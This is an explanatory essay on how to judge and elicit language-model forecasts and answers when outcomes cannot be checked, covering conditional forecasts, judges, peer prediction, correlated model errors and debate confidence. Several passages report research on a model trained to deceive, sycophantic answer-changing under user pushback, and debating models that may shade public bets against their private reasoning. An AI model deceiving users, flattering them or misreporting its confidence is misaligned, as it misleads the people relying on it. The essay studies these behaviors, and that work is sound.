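Conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are hard to check. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind the best superforecasters. The experts' judgements are informal, and the institute is preparing a new test.

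An accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what causes what. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that is politically possible only when many people are dying. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, and the government adopts the measure in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones.

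| | Death rate with the measure | Death rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 8% | 10% |
| Mild outbreak | 1% | 2% |
| Accurate conditional forecast | 7.3% | 2.8% |

The measure saves lives in both kinds of outbreak, but the conditional forecasts make it look deadly. Forecasting severe and mild outbreaks separately solves this. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a model. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

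The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect directly. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to predict than the game, but he sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts should be different in the real world, an assumption that is also untested.

Forecasters with good records can still do badly on a new subject, as forecasts of AI progress show. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single surprise at 5% is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated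 it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

Conversely, people with good records of predicting AI may predict politics poorly. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of early predictions about AI. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

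### Consistent answers can all be wrong

Coherence checks don't require a known outcome, so they work on all four kinds of question, but they can't show that consistent answers are correct.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for a consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. On one comparison task, human labels never contradicted one another but were right only 60% of the time. In another test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing because it had no way to discover this rule.

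A model's answers may also track something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning from a fact-checking website. Most of the methods they tried on a small Llama model picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. They also mixed maths problems with political value judgements to test whether the methods would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. No method reliably did well on either challenge.

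### Betting on a judge

A judge can settle almost any question, but the forecaster then has a reason to predict the judge instead of the truth. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If a forecaster gives a claim probability *p* of being true, the chance that the judge accepts it is

0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

A forecaster who is 90% sure of the claim should therefore report 75% (0.72 + 0.03). Reporting 90% would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.0225. They should also not pay 80p for a contract that pays £1 if the judge accepts the claim.

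Someone who knows the judge's error rates can recover 0.9 from the report by computing (0.75 − 0.3)/0.5, but this doubles any error in the report. The calculation also assumes that the error rates are the same for every claim. If the judge accepts false claims more often when they are well written, training a model on the verdicts will reward good writing as well as accuracy.

Some prediction markets already depend on judges, and language models could do part of the work. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a test in which a model settled sports questions with 99.7% accuracy, but questions about politics and cryptocurrency with only 84–85%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compares five models' answers with the votes that settled 259 disputed markets on Polymarket, and concludes that models can approximate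 the votes, though some are less reliable than others. The votes served as the answer key, so the study measures how well the models matched the voters, who may have been wrong.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that the traders submit. A trader could then influence the result by withholding unfavorable evidence, so the payment scheme is designed to limit what anyone can gain by doing so.

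### Paying forecasters by comparison with one another

Peer prediction scores answers without a judge by comparing each person's answer with other people's. The simplest version pays people for agreeing, so they earn the most by giving the answer they expect from others and lose money if they report something the others missed.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps an "expert" model predict another model's answer. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. If the expert gives the other model's answer a 40% chance at first and a 60% chance after reading the first model's answer, the first model scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An answer that leaves the expert's prediction unchanged scores zero, and one that misleads the expert scores below zero.

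Qiu and colleagues prove that no model gains by lying if the others are honest and all the models start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. If the group is large and varied, the result still holds approximately when those beliefs differ.

The test of the method used a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to deceive. Training it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge. However, only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive, so honest answers were good predictors of most of the others. The proofs do not cover models that coordinate their lies.

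The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a group answer "true" and everyone predicted 50%. Answering "true" scores ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and "false" scores ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions. People can expect a higher score from answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who thinks the answer is "true" should therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts.

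Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a model to stop agreeing with users when its own judgement differed. Repeated answers from the same model served as the group's answers. When users pushed back on its true-or-false answers, the trained model changed them 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

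The training used no answer key, but it could raise accuracy only because the model's own view was usually right. As Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge, the method elicits what the model believes, which may be wrong. A scheme in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has a related limit. It rewards statistical dependence between models' answers over many questions, and its proof implies that a model that consistently swapped "true" and "false" would score just as well.

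A self-resolving prediction market applies the same idea to probabilities. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last forecast replaces the outcome. If that forecast is *r*, someone who moved the market from *q*₀ to *q* receives

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

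Moving the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.09 if it is 50%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little information arrives after them for the final forecast to be a fair test of theirs.

Reporting honestly is a forecaster's best strategy here if enough later forecasters have their own information, because no single report can then change the final forecast much. The proof also assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent conditional on the right answer.

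Settling an ordinary market at its last price is much less safe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a contract is worth. The survey describes a market on whether published experiments would replicate. Researchers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long, and those prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so this is no evidence that self-resolving markets work.

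### When forecasters share their mistakes

Different language models probably do not have independent information, because companies train them on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for people is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

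Suppose three forecasters have equally large errors and no overall bias. Averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 53% if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 15% if it is 0.77. Asking two more models would therefore have added little.

The correlation is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast. Two forecasters who always say about 50% will have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they reason in different ways. The models were also old and could not search for news.

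*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Without an answer key, a user would not know which model was best.

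Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

Agreement between models can still help identify correct answers if the models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote among independently trained models can select correct answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning. Its tests included maths and multiple-choice problems, which have definite answers. On a contested question, a user can't easily tell whether the models' mistakes are independent.

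### Two debaters who both expect to win

Debates raise both problems, since a judge decides the winner and the debaters may misjudge their own arguments. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy questions over three rounds. After writing each speech, a model placed a "bet" from 0 to 100 on how likely it thought it was to win. Each of the four conditions had 60 debates.

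| Debate | First bet | Second bet | Final bet | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told they had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Two sides of a debate can't both have a 75% chance of winning. Confidence also rose on average as the models read more of their opponents' arguments. Prompting the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points.

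These results do not depend on knowing who won, which is helpful because Prasad and Nguyen found that AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts. The judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A model on that side could reasonably have been 70% confident of winning, but its opponent should then have been 30% confident.

Making the bets public hardly changed them. Prasad and Nguyen suspect that the models adjusted their public bets strategically, because public bets conflicted with numbers in the models' private reasoning 20.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for private bets. That difference is small, and when bets without numbers in the reasoning are included, public bets were too high for the reasoning slightly less often than private ones (10.0% compared with 11.6%).

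No money or points depended on the bets, so a model lost nothing by betting 100. The models were also told to argue for one side, and some of their confidence may have been part of that role. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model judges a case poorly while arguing it than that models are always this overconfident. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### How people read a model's confidence

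Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if it is conveyed accurately to the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they assigned the higher probability to the right answer about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' token probabilities scored 75–78%, so they contained useful information that the models' explanations did not convey.

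Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at spotting mistakes. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, people's estimates became better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The multiple-choice participants also answered the questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the expertise to find a better answer and agreed with the model 82% of the time. Similarly, an honest warning can make someone with a hard-to-check question more careful, but it doesn't give them the right answer.

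### What stated odds are worth

When the answer to a question won't be known for a long time, a user can treat a model's stated odds as an estimate, but should trust them less the more the question differs from those the model has a record on. A good record on events three months away is weak evidence that the model can forecast events in 2100. The user can also ask for forecasts of earlier milestones and compare them with what happens.

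When an answer is expensive to verify, the model's stated probability can help a user decide whether to pay for a check. Suppose acting on a claim gains £20 if it is true and loses £80 if it is false. At a probability of 90%, acting gains £10 on average. A perfect check would avoid the 10% chance of losing £80, so it is worth up to £8. If the model is overconfident, and claims it rates at 90% are true only 70% of the time, acting loses £10 on average and the value of a check rises to as much as £14.

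The odds stated for a conditional question describe what is likely to happen if the condition comes about, and they may be little guide to the condition's effect. A user who wants to know the effect can ask for forecasts with and without the condition, holding other likely causes fixed. The difference between those forecasts is only a hypothesis, and an experiment or a comparison with similar past cases is better evidence.

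If experts disagree about what would count as an answer, a probability has no clear meaning until the user chooses a standard. For example, the probability that a war was justified depends on what justifies a war, so one model could answer 80% and another 30% without either having made a factual mistake. By contrast, the probability that most historians would call the war justified is a forecast about historians, which a survey could test.
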